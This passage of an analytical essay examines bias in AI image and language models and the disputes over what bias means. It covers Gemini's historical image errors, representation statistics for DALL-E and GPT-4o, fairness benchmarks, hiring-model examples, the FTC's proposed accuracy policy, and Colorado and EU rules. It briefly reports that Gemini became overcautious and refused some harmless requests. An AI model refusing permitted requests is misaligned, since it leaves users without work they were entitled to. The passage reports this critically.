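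Google's Gemini chatbot had a similar problem in February 2024. Its image generator produced black Vikings and Asian Nazis for users who hadn't asked for them, as Huang, Yan and colleagues (2025) recount in *FACT-OR-FAIR*. Three weeks after launching the feature, Google stopped it from generating images of people. In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (Raghavan, 2024), a senior vice president at the company explained that Gemini has users all over the world, so someone who asks for football players may want to see a range of people. But a request for a particular kind of person, or for people in a historical setting, should produce an accurate picture. Raghavan wrote that Google's tuning had failed to allow for cases that clearly shouldn't show a range, and that Gemini had also become so cautious that it refused some harmless requests.

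The images of Asian Nazis were errors by Google's own standard, and historical records are enough to show this. Showing a range of people as football players is harder to classify as a correction or a value judgment. Raghavan justifies it by saying that users may want it, which a survey could test, but he gives no figure for how wide the range should be.

| Step | What the company changed | Stated target |
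| --- | --- | --- |
| DALL-E 2, reweighting | Training data | The unfiltered image collection |
| DALL-E 2, July 2022 | The system around the model, by an unstated method | The diversity of the world's population |
| DALL-E 3, 2023 | Prompts | A broad range of identities, not tied to any region |
| Gemini, 2024 | "Tuning", with no statement of whether this affected training or prompts | A range of people, except where the request or history rules it out |

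OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025), which covers the successor to DALL-E 3, reports separate tests for open and historical requests. For open requests such as "a doctor", OpenAI measured how much the people in the images varied over 20 attempts. For historical requests such as "the founding fathers", it measured how often the people shown had the expected traits.

| | DALL-E 3 | GPT-4o |
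| --- | --- | --- |
| Women, in pictures of one person | 14% | 21% |
| People classified as white, in pictures of one person | 90% | 67% |
| Open requests for one person that produced both sexes | 35% | 46% |
| Expected traits, for historical and similar requests | 92% | 97% |

Variety and historical accuracy both improved, which is possible because they concern different requests. OpenAI says its data doesn't imply that any one balance of gender or race is correct. But it plans to measure progress by entropy, which is highest when every group appears equally often, so a move towards 50% women would count as progress for nurses and builders alike. OpenAI doesn't expect to reach either extreme but doesn't say where between them it would stop.

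The 14% for DALL-E 3 is surprising, because OpenAI had found in 2023 that early users' pictures of people mostly showed young white women. Those users had an earlier version of the system and wrote their own requests, whereas the later test used a fixed list. A developer who relied on only one of these results might shift the gender balance the wrong way for the other set of requests.

*ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) and *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) report how well OpenAI's safeguards prevent harmful images but give no results on demographic representation.

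### Diversity instructions and historical facts

Wan, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation*, tested whether instructions to show diverse people cause historical errors. They compiled 756 groups of participants in real events, 600 for testing race and 156 for testing gender. GPT-4o proposed the events and used Wikipedia to label who took part, and two volunteers judged about 93% of a sample of the labels correct. The researchers then asked image generators for the faces of representative participants, with and without a diversity instruction. The table shows DALL-E 3's results for race, using seven categories.

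| Instruction | Accuracy on the largest group | Accuracy on which groups are present | Extra racial groups per picture |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 77.4% | 64.9% | 1.3 |
| Show people from diverse racial groups | 72.3% | 56.6% | 2.0 |
| The same, plus facts from Wikipedia | 78.2% | 68.6% | 1.0 |

The first measure understates the errors. It scores a picture on whether each of the seven categories is correctly shown as the largest or not the largest. A picture with the wrong largest category gets two categories wrong and the other five right, so it still scores 71%.

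DALL-E 3 showed too many racial groups even without the diversity instruction, and the instruction made this worse. In the third row, a language model first looked up who had taken part in the event and added this to the request. The pictures were then more accurate than those made with no diversity instruction. The errors therefore came from applying the instruction without the relevant facts. The experiment shows that a single sentence in a prompt can produce errors like Gemini's with no change to the training data, but not that Gemini's errors had the same cause.

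### Comparing pictures with the workforce

Researchers can compare generated pictures of present-day occupations with labour statistics. For *A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2025), Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues gave five open models 3,217 prompts that didn't mention gender, and kept about 2.3 million pictures in which software could identify the gender of the people shown. For 365 occupations, they compared the share of women in the pictures with the share in the US workforce. The percentages below are calculated from their counts.

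| Model | Mostly male occupations that the model made more male | Mostly female occupations that the model made more female |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flux | 86% | 61% |
| Flux-Schnell | 88% | 63% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 85% | 53% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 79% | 42% |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 82% | 41% |

A model that only exaggerated majorities would have high values in both columns, while one that only added men everywhere would have a high value in the first and a low value in the second. The Flux models are closer to the first pattern, and the two medium-sized Stable Diffusion models are closer to the second. Correcting the Flux models by adding women to every occupation would move many of their mostly male occupations towards the workforce figures, but it would move 61% of their mostly female ones further away.

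Contreras (2025), in *Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias*, also reports amplified gender patterns in 965 pictures from 13 commercial models. For most everyday activities, there are no statistics to compare the pictures with. Girrbach and colleagues found that women appeared in only about 3% of pictures of people mowing lawns and 9% of pictures of people playing computer games. They suspect that the models exaggerate gender differences here too, but say they can demonstrate this only for occupations.

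Some apparent amplification may come from how researchers phrase their prompts. Girrbach and colleagues cite evidence for this, and Seshadri and colleagues have studied the question in detail. In a hypothetical collection of 100 pictures of engineers, 30 show women. The captions say "female engineer" for 20 of the women, and just "engineer" for the other 10 and for all 70 men. A model that has learned these captions perfectly will show a woman in 10 out of 80 pictures, or 12.5%, when someone asks for "an engineer". The drop from 30% looks like amplification, even though the model has accurately matched the pictures whose captions resemble the prompt.

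Reweighting would only partly help. If each picture of a woman counted 2.33 times, women would make up half of the weighted collection but only a quarter of the pictures with the plain caption. A developer who wants "an engineer" to produce women half the time would have to change the captions, rewrite the requests or use a larger weight.

### Facts about groups and judgements about individuals

Huang and colleagues tried to separate questions that call for facts from questions that call for equal treatment. They collected 19 US statistics, such as poverty, life expectancy and crime rates, with breakdowns by race or gender, and wrote two kinds of question about each:

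- **Objective questions** ask which group has the highest or lowest rate.
- **Subjective questions** describe a situation involving individuals. For example, a security guard has to decide which of four people is least likely to have been shoplifting, knowing only their name, age, gender and ethnic background.

The researchers gave image generators simpler versions of the questions, such as a request for a portrait of someone likely to shoplift. They wanted correct answers to objective questions, and answers to subjective questions that were spread evenly across groups or at least didn't depend on whether the question asked for the highest or the lowest. They combined the evenness and consistency of the subjective answers into a fairness score from 0 to 100.

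| Model | Objective questions about gender, correct | Objective questions about race, correct | Fairness on subjective questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 95.6% | 54.6% | 97.3 |
| Llama 3.2 | 96.7% | 47.2% | 97.9 |
| DALL-E 3 | 58.4% | 30.3% | 90.6 |
| Flux 1.1 Pro | 49.1% | 23.5% | 61.0 |
| Random guessing | 50% | 25% | 100 |

The image generators did little better than chance on the objective questions. Their results for race are less reliable because the software that classified the faces got race wrong in about a fifth of the cases people checked. The language models did well on fairness, but their answers were easy to sway. When the prompt stated which racial group had the highest or lowest rate, they chose a person from that group 41% to 53% of the time, compared with 25% by chance.

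Huang and colleagues also proved that there is a trade-off between accuracy and evenness. Suppose a question has k options and a model gives the right answer a share a of the time. The remaining 1 − a has to go to the k − 1 wrong answers, and the answers are most even when each wrong one gets an equal part, (1 − a)/(k − 1). The highest possible entropy, on a scale from 0 to 1, is therefore

−[a × ln(a) + (1 − a) × ln((1 − a)/(k − 1))] / ln(k)

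| Correct answers | Highest evenness with two options | Highest evenness with four options |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| 70% | 0.88 | 0.68 |
| 90% | 0.47 | 0.31 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 |

The theorem is correct, but it applies only when someone demands both accuracy and evenness on the same question. Nobody has reason to want half of a model's answers to be that men live longer than women. Huang and colleagues score objective questions for accuracy and subjective ones for fairness, so a model could get full marks on both, and GPT-4o comes close on gender. The theorem therefore doesn't show that a fairer model must be less accurate.

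The target for the subjective questions is more debatable. Huang and colleagues argue that a higher crime rate in a group doesn't make every member of it more likely to commit a crime. They are right, and better information about a person can make the group's rate irrelevant. But if the rates differ and the guard knows nothing else, a calibrated model would give the four people different probabilities. Giving them equal probabilities is therefore a value target. The case for it is strong, because people shouldn't come under suspicion for their race whatever the statistics are. But a model that picks one of the four at random still accuses somebody. A better answer would be that nothing in the descriptions is a reason to suspect anyone.

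### When models should treat groups differently

*Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan and colleagues, 2025) similarly distinguishes descriptive tests of language models, which ask about the world as it is, from normative tests, which ask for a judgement based on stated values. Correlation tests don't specify which of the two the model should do. For example, a test might ask a model to complete "The woman worked as" and "The man worked as", then count any difference between the answers as bias. A developer can't tell from the result whether the model is wrong about the workforce or has failed to meet an ideal.

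Wang and colleagues reviewed 37 fairness tests and found that a model could get a perfect score on 32 of them by ignoring group differences. More than half were correlation tests. Their own test has eight parts with 2,000 questions each. The right answer treats groups differently in half of the questions and alike in the other half, so a model can't succeed by always doing one or the other.

Two parts of the set concern occupations. One asks which groups were overrepresented in a given job in 2020, which can be checked against employment records. The other asks whether there should be a greater effort to bring people from some group into a job. Its answer key marks "yes" as correct for underrepresented groups, and Wang and colleagues accept that people with other values may disagree. They advise against averaging the eight scores because a single number would mix factual mistakes with disagreements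 about values.

Researchers tested ten models and found that existing methods for reducing bias can make models worse at recognising relevant differences. *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (October 2026) proposes that models often have the knowledge to recognise these differences, but fall back on treating everyone alike when they have to identify the differences and make a decision at the same time. In that study, ten models were asked to state which differences mattered before deciding. Across four sets of questions, this worked significantly better than asking for a decision straight away. The gain doesn't prove the explanation, since taking a problem in steps can help for other reasons, but it shows that developers can reduce some of these errors without retraining the model.

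### The bias dilemma

Deery and Bailey (2022), in *The Bias Dilemma*, argue that removing bias from a language model has a drawback even when it works. People write in sexist and racist ways, and a model that has learned this contains accurate information about how they write. Removing the bias destroys some of that information, but leaving the bias in risks spreading it or making it worse.

They compare the first option to an imaginary camera called the iBlur, which blurs anything immoral in a scene. If it photographs a robbery, the police can't use the picture to identify the robber. We expect people to behave morally, but we expect a camera to record what is in front of it, partly because an accurate record helps us hold people responsible.

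Deery and Bailey usually prefer to leave the model alone and control its outputs. Similarly, some orchestras have musicians audition behind a screen, which doesn't remove the panel's prejudices but keeps them from affecting whom it hires. Deery and Bailey add that, in practice, training texts are too vast to clean and trained models are hard to correct.

One objection is that the texts were never an accurate record, because they leave out marginalised people. Deery and Bailey take this seriously. They mention that Kodak developed its colour film around images of white people, so it reproduced darker skin badly, and they call a camera with such film inaccurate in that respect. They treat poor sampling as a separate problem from the bias in what people write, which seems right. Giving more weight to underrepresented writers makes the model a better record of how people write, so the argument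 for accurate records supports it. The dilemma would remain, because even a complete record would contain plenty of prejudice.

The camera comparison fits some uses better than others. A historian who asks how newspapers described women in the 1950s wants a record, and a model that made the descriptions more equal would distort it, like the iBlur. Someone who asks for a picture of an engineer isn't asking about a particular person, so a picture of a woman and a picture of a man can both be faithful to the request. The developer can choose between them without hiding any fact.

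Controlling outputs also requires a rule for when to intervene. Rewriting prompts for DALL-E 3 leaves the model's knowledge intact, as Deery and Bailey recommend, but it sometimes changed what users had asked for. However, a developer can correct a bad rule without retraining the model.

### "A picture of a chief executive"

Suppose women make up 12% of the pictures of chief executives in a developer's filtered image collection, down from 15% before filtering. Women hold 25% of such jobs worldwide, or 30% if countries are weighted by their number of users. All of these figures are invented. The developer can give pictures of women more weight in training, or leave the model alone and add "a woman" to some requests. The table assumes that both methods work perfectly.

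| What the pictures should match | Share of women | Weight of a picture of a woman relative to a man | Requests that get "a woman" added | Chance that four pictures show only men |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The filtered collection | 12% | 1 | 0% | 60% |
| The original collection | 15% | 1.3 | 3% | 52% |
| Chief executives worldwide | 25% | 2.4 | 15% | 32% |
| Chief executives where users live | 30% | 3.1 | 20% | 24% |
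| A world with equal numbers | 50% | 7.3 | 43% | 6% |

The reweighting of DALL-E 2 corresponds to the second row. The target OpenAI announced in July 2022 gives roughly the numbers in the last row, because about half of the world's people are women. But those numbers describe people in general, not chief executives.

Even the third row depends on whom the developer counts. The share of women may differ between the heads of the largest listed companies and the heads of all registered firms, and the request doesn't specify which group to count.

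A single picture can't misrepresent any of these shares, since chief executives of both sexes exist. The shares matter when one person sees many pictures or many people each see one. A user who gets four men from one request can't tell whether the system never shows women or shows them a quarter of the time. The system could include exactly one woman in every set of four, which would match the worldwide figure and avoid all-male sets.

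A more detailed request can settle the target. If a user asks for a picture of the board of a particular company in 1960, the system should find out who was on it. If the picture is for a leaflet encouraging girls to go into business, the user probably wants a woman, whatever the statistics are. A user who wants to know how many chief executives are women needs a number, which no single picture can provide.

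OpenAI says it eventually wants to adapt pictures to the user's location when a request leaves details open. If it does this by matching local statistics, a user who asks for pictures of a chief executive in a country where 5% of chief executives are women would see a woman in about one picture in 20.

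## Disputes over what counts as bias

In a country where one in 20 chief executives is a woman, an image generator that showed a woman in one out of 20 pictures of chief executives would match the employment figures. Some users would still call it biased, even if they knew the figures. Danks and London (2017), in *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems*, define bias as deviation from a standard, which may be statistical, moral or legal. Kelly's *Bias: A Philosophical Study* (2022) similarly describes bias as a systematic departure from a norm, which excludes random mistakes. A thermometer that always reads two degrees too high is biased, while one that reads two degrees too high as often as two degrees too low is unreliable.

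### One hiring model, several standards

A firm tests a hiring model on 100 men and 100 women, then gives everyone a two-week trial to see who can do the job. In the trial, 60 men and 40 women prove suitable.

| | Men | Women |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Suitable applicants whom the model recommends | 54 of 60 (90%) | 36 of 40 (90%) |
| Unsuitable applicants whom the model recommends | 4 of 40 (10%) | 6 of 60 (10%) |
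| All applicants whom the model recommends | 58 of 100 (58%) | 42 of 100 (42%) |
| Recommended applicants who are suitable | 54 of 58 (93%) | 36 of 42 (86%) |

One manager says an employer's model for recommending candidates is unbiased because it recommends suitable women and suitable men at the same rate. Another says it is biased because it recommends more men than women, and she thinks women have had less access to training. They agree on the numbers but disagree about whether an employer should make up for unequal training, so further tests of the model won't settle the matter.

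A statistician might compare the model's totals with the trial and find a slight bias against men, since the model recommends 58 men when 60 are suitable and 42 women when 40 are. A lawyer would instead look to guidelines that US agencies adopted in 1978, which generally treat a selection rate below four fifths of the highest group's as evidence of adverse impact. The women's rate is 72% of the men's. But an employer can defend a practice with unequal effects by showing that it is job-related and necessary for the business, so the lawyer also needs facts about the job.

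Meeting one standard can mean departing from another. Danks and London point out that a developer may deliberately use statistical bias to offset a moral bias. If the firm recommended 58 women to match the 58 men, at least 18 of the women would be unsuitable according to the trial.

Some disputes about bias are factual, however. If the second manager thinks the assessors underrated women, she is disputing the figure of 40, and another trial with better assessors could show whether she is right.

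### The case against hidden steering

In the United States, the federal government and its critics are arguing about both kinds of question at once. President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 in December 2025. It directed the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, to explain when federal law overrides state laws that "require alterations to the truthful outputs of AI models" (quoted in Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, 2026). The FTC responded on 1 July 2026 with a proposed *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), which both of its commissioners approved.

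The law firm Steptoe sets out the reasoning in *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws*. It amounts to this:

1. AI companies tell their customers, directly or by implication, that their systems aim for the best output that technical limits allow.
2. Consumers therefore reasonably expect a system to pursue accuracy, or whatever other goal the user sets.
3. A company may deliberately steer its system towards a different objective. It may do so because of its own politics, public pressure or a state law against discriminatory effects.
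4. Consumers who don't know this may pay for a product that doesn't work as advertised, or rely on answers that are worse by design.
5. Section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits practices that are likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions.
6. Undisclosed steering is therefore likely to be illegal, whatever the company's motive.
7. A state law that requires such steering conflicts with the FTC Act, and federal law overrides it to that extent.

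The FTC mainly objects to companies that distort answers to factual questions to correct what they consider "historical injustices". It doesn't object to ordinary mistakes, such as a chatbot inventing a reference. According to the law firm Spencer Fane, the agency also accepts that systems balance several goals, including brevity and clarity, and that users may ask for fiction. Its argument against deliberate distortion is strong. No woman signed the US Constitution, so a chatbot that includes women among the signers is wrong, and a company that trained it to do this while advertising its accuracy has misled people.

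The National Consumer Law Center (2026) criticizes the evidence for the second premise. The FTC cites a finding that 91% of users of one company's system didn't check its answers. The Center replies that the study could track only 11 of the 24 habits it considered good practice, and would have missed anyone who checked an answer outside the chat. The Center also cites a 2026 Quinnipiac University poll in which 76% of Americans said they could trust AI only some of the time or hardly ever. The poll undermines the claim that people generally trust AI, but the premise could still be true, because someone can expect a system to aim at accuracy while doubting that it succeeds.

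The third premise is more problematic because the FTC treats an effort to reduce discriminatory effects as a move away from accuracy. Whether such an effort would make the hiring model less accurate depends on whether the trial judged women correctly. The Lawyers' Committee notes that the FTC cites no documented case of a company deceiving users by complying with a civil rights law or a state AI law.

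The focus on deliberate steering also leaves out much statistical bias. A lender that trains its model on only 20 people from group B, and doesn't adjust for this, may predict badly for that group without deliberately steering the model. This omission is consistent with a law against deception, which concerns what companies lead people to believe. But by the same reasoning, a lender that knows its model is much worse for group B and still sells it as accurate may also be deceiving its customers.

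### What Colorado requires

The only state AI law that the FTC names is Colorado's. The original version, passed in 2024, required developers and users of AI systems to take reasonable care to prevent "algorithmic discrimination", which covered unlawful differences in treatment or impact. It never took effect. Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block it in April 2026, according to PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* (2026). The US Department of Justice joined the case, arguing that the law would itself force developers to discriminate, in violation of the Constitution. In May, Colorado's legislature replaced the law with Senate Bill 26-189.

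The new law starts on 1 January 2027. Three digital-rights groups summarise it in *Comments of Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and the Electronic Frontier* (2026):

- It covers automated systems that materially influence important decisions in areas such as education, employment, housing, lending, insurance and health care. It excludes systems not intended for such uses.
- Developers must supply specified documentation.
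- Organisations that use the systems must notify the people affected.
- If someone sues for discrimination under existing state law, the new law determines how to divide the fault. A developer is responsible only for uses that it intended, documented, advertised or otherwise provided for.

Only the state's attorney general can enforce the new duties, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. Enforcement may start late. According to PPC Land, a federal court order from April bars the attorney general from enforcing the original law or any amendment until state rulemaking ends and the court has ruled.

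The FTC says in a footnote that the revised law "poses many of the same concerns" as the original. This is hard to reconcile with the duties listed above, none of which requires a developer to change a prediction. A developer might still change one for fear of a discrimination lawsuit, but that pressure comes mainly from civil rights laws that also apply to human decisions. The FTC's reasoning would then apply to those laws as much as to Colorado's.

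It is also doubtful whether the FTC could override a state law in this way. EPIC's *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2026) argues that only Congress can do so, and that most enacted state AI laws require disclosure. The digital-rights groups cite a precedent. In 2005, the Federal Communications Commission published a policy statement on open internet access. It later tried to enforce those principles against the cable company Comcast, and an appeals court threw out its order in 2010.

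The FTC accepted public comments on its proposal until 31 July 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *Policy statement addressing suppression of accuracy in artificial intelligence systems* (2026) then listed the FTC as processing the comments, and we know of no final version as of early December. In August, the FTC announced that it would stop pursuing disparate-impact claims, according to Free Press' *The FTC Has Joined the Trump Administration's War on Racial Justice*. Such claims concern policies that look neutral but have discriminatory effects. A model like the firm's could therefore count as biased under a state's law even if the FTC does not pursue the case.

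### Is the unadjusted output the accurate one?

Civil rights groups reject the claim that debiasing makes a truthful model less truthful. The National Consumer Law Center says that debiasing "makes systems more accurate, not less", and the Lawyers' Committee calls bias "itself a source of inaccurate AI outputs". They attribute the inaccuracy to unrepresentative data, biased labels and records shaped by past discrimination. The ACLU (2026) adds that some groups are underrepresented in useful data and overrepresented in criminal records.

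One of the ACLU's examples shows that whether an adjustment makes a system more accurate depends on what the system is meant to predict. LinkedIn's system for recommending candidates favoured men, apparently because they pursued jobs more aggressively, not because they were better qualified. The system may have predicted accurately who would apply, but that was the wrong measure if LinkedIn wanted to find the best-qualified people. Ranking qualified women higher would make the system more accurate at identifying the best-qualified candidates but less accurate at predicting who would apply.

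The Lawyers' Committee gives the example of a tenant-screening system that approves white applicants and rejects "similarly situated" black ones. If "similarly situated" means equally likely to pay the rent, the system is wrong about at least one group, and correcting the error improves accuracy. If it means having the same income and credit score, the groups' chances of paying might still differ for reasons missing from the records, so the system could be accurate yet treat people unfairly.

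The ACLU also argues that refusing someone a job because of their race is conduct, which governments can prohibit as they prohibit selling contraband, whether or not the employer's prediction was correct. This is a better defence of discrimination law than the claim that debiasing always helps accuracy, because it holds even when the data is accurate. The FTC concedes that consumers wouldn't expect a system to produce content that the First Amendment clearly doesn't protect, and the ACLU replies that they don't expect illegal discrimination either.

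### Who decides what is accurate?

The digital-rights groups object that the government shouldn't judge truth at all. They compare the proposal to a rule that newspapers must either report what an agency considers accurate or print a prominent notice of their ideology. They also warn that a future FTC could use the same power against models for their answers about climate change or vaccines. CyberScoop reports that even some of the administration's ideological allies fear political censorship of AI outputs.

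They argue on technical grounds that there is no unaltered model to go back to. After its first round of training, a language model continues text and is a poor assistant. To make it answer questions, developers must choose which answers to reward. The groups say accuracy is a clear idea for a medical classifier, less clear for a system that judges job applications, and "incoherent" for a language model's behaviour as a whole.

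They are right about the baseline, but "incoherent" is too strong. A developer can ask a model 1,000 factual questions and count the correct answers, or check whether its stated probabilities are calibrated. The developer's choice of questions affects the result, but two models that answer the same questions can still differ in accuracy. Accuracy applies to everything except open requests, such as "write a story about a surgeon".

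The proposal may also be narrower than its critics fear. Tech Policy Press' *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* points out that the legal analysis covers statements about AI models, not statements by them. On this reading, the FTC could sue a company for promising neutrality and secretly breaking the promise, but not for selling a chatbot with openly liberal or conservative views. The digital-rights groups answer that the FTC reads a promise of accuracy into very general advertising, so a company would have to build its product to fit that reading or publish a disclaimer. They note that the FTC's own examples of advertising differ, with xAI selling Grok as "truth-seeking" and "unfiltered" and Anthropic describing Claude as "safe, accurate, and secure". The FTC admits that "the exact line of what constitutes bias may be difficult to draw", which gives companies reason to avoid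 anything near it.

The proposal has some qualified support. Sayyed (2026), in *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Policy Statement*, calls the concern genuine, because people who rely on AI for important decisions deserve to know if it pursues objectives they wouldn't expect. He endorses several parts of the proposal but thinks others depart from the FTC's established methods. Leah Siskind, a former government technology official, told CyberScoop that companies face legitimate questions about accuracy and deliberate manipulation. She found in her research that authoritarian propaganda is overrepresented in language models' answers, partly because governments plant material for the models to learn from.

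Siskind's example supports the worry about hidden manipulation, but it also gives a reason not to treat unadjusted outputs as truthful. If a government publishes 10,000 web pages repeating one false claim, and only 100 other pages mention the subject, a model trained on all of them equally reflects the web accurately but may well repeat the claim. A developer who gives the government's pages a weight of 0.001 alters the output and makes it more accurate.

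### Testing the two slogans

Removing bias can be said to reduce accuracy or to improve it, and both claims can be true of the same adjustment. Suppose a firm changes its hiring model to recommend 50 men and 50 women, replacing 8 of the men it would have recommended with 8 women. All its other decisions stay the same, so any change in accuracy must come from these 16.

According to the trial, 5 of the 8 men and 3 of the 8 women are suitable. The firm was right to drop 3 of the men and add 3 of the women, so 6 of the changes are improvements and 10 are mistakes. Accuracy falls from 90% to 88%. But suppose the assessors knew each applicant's sex and underrated women, and assessors in a second, blind trial find 6 of the 8 women suitable, with no change for the men. Now 9 of the changes are improvements and 7 are mistakes, so the adjustment raises accuracy by 1 percentage point.

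Whether an adjustment helps therefore depends on what is wrong with the data and on what the developer aims for.

| State of the data | Adjustment | Effect on accuracy in the real population |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Too few examples from a group, but typical ones | Weights that match the population | Often improves, though a few heavy weights add random error and a large network may barely change |
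| Labels that understate one group's results | A rule that the groups' results should be equal | Improves if the true results are equal or nearly so, and may fall if they aren't |
| Examples missing for an unknown reason | Weights that match the groups' sizes | Can improve or get worse |
| Complete data with correct labels | Equal rates for groups whose true rates differ | Usually falls |

Defrance and colleagues' tests on student results and census data provide the clearest experimental support for the second and fourth rows. "Suppresses" is a strong word for the 1.3 points of accuracy lost in the census test, though losses can be much larger.

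The FTC's slogan is true when reweighting aims at a value target that differs from the facts, and the civil rights groups' slogan is true when reweighting successfully corrects an inaccuracy. Neither slogan therefore applies to "debiasing" in general. To tell which one applies to a particular model, a regulator needs outcomes from the target population that the same bias hasn't affected, such as the results of the blind trial.

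### What disclosure would settle

The FTC would let a company pursue other objectives if the company disclosed them clearly. A line in the terms of service wouldn't be enough, and the further the system departed from what people expect, the more prominent and persistent the notice would have to be.

The firm that sells the hiring model could write: "We adjusted this model to recommend men and women equally often. In our trial, this reduced its accuracy from 90% to 88%." An employer who read this would know the target and the measured loss of accuracy, and could buy a different product. Outsiders could test whether the model meets the target. The employer would no longer have grounds to complain about a hidden objective.

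The notice wouldn't show whether the trial had underrated women, in which case the 88% is wrong. It also wouldn't show that employers ought to recommend equal numbers. The adjustment might still be illegal, because the Civil Rights Act of 1991 prohibits US employers from altering the results of employment tests on the basis of sex. The notice would do little for applicants, who can't choose which model an employer uses.

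The wording affects whether a government can require the notice. The digital-rights groups argue that the First Amendment may allow a government to require companies to disclose plain facts, such as a model's sources of training data or its system prompt (the developer's standing instructions). Making a company declare that it puts ideology above accuracy would be different, because the company would have to condemn itself in the government's terms. "We recommend men and women equally often" is closer to a plain fact. In one 2026 study, 89% of participants at least somewhat supported publishing the system prompt, but that would not reveal a target that the developer had built into the training weights.

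A disclosure rule that applies only to companies that adjust their models would miss some objectives that could surprise users. For example, an employer who expects a model to find capable people might want to know that it was trained, without adjustment, to imitate past managers' choices. If every developer stated what its model predicts, which population the data should match and how it checked, employers could compare adjusted and unadjusted models.

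### What the EU asks of training data

Article 10 of the EU's AI Act regulates the training data of "high-risk" AI systems, which include those that select job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness, but not those that detect financial fraud. The data must be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors, all in view of the system's intended purpose. Developers must also look for biases that could harm people's fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination, and take suitable steps against them.

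These duties don't apply yet. They were due to cover hiring and credit systems from August 2026, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus moved the date to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, the date is now 2 August 2028. The National Law Review gives both dates in "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (July 2026).

Each duty combines questions of fact with choices.

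| Duty | What evidence can settle | What somebody has to choose |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Representative data | Whether the data resembles the people the system will assess | The purpose, and how close a match is "sufficient" |
| Complete data without errors | Who is missing and which labels are wrong | How much effort to spend on finding out |
| Data that suits the place and setting of use | Whether applicants in Spain differ from the Dutch ones in the data | Which differences matter for the purpose |
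| Action against harmful biases | How large the gaps between groups are, and what causes them | Which gaps to reduce and by how much, within the limits of discrimination law |

A model's purpose has the most influence on what counts as bias, because it determines which labels are errors. Managers' past hiring decisions are correct labels for a model that predicts whom the firm would hire, but not always for one that predicts who can do the job. The developer chooses the purpose, though discrimination law limits how the developer can use the model.

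"Representative" is also open to interpretation. The Act requires "appropriate statistical properties" for the groups concerned, without specifying whether this means the right proportions or enough examples of each group. If 5% of the applicants for a job are women, a developer could satisfy both readings by collecting data on 950 men and 500 women and weighting each woman's record one-tenth as heavily as each man's.

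Unlike the FTC's proposal, Article 10 can be breached by unrepresentative data even if the developer made no adjustments to steer the model. It also requires developers to formulate their assumptions about what the data is supposed to measure and represent. If a firm writes that its data measures "suitability for the job, as judged by our managers," a regulator can check that claim.
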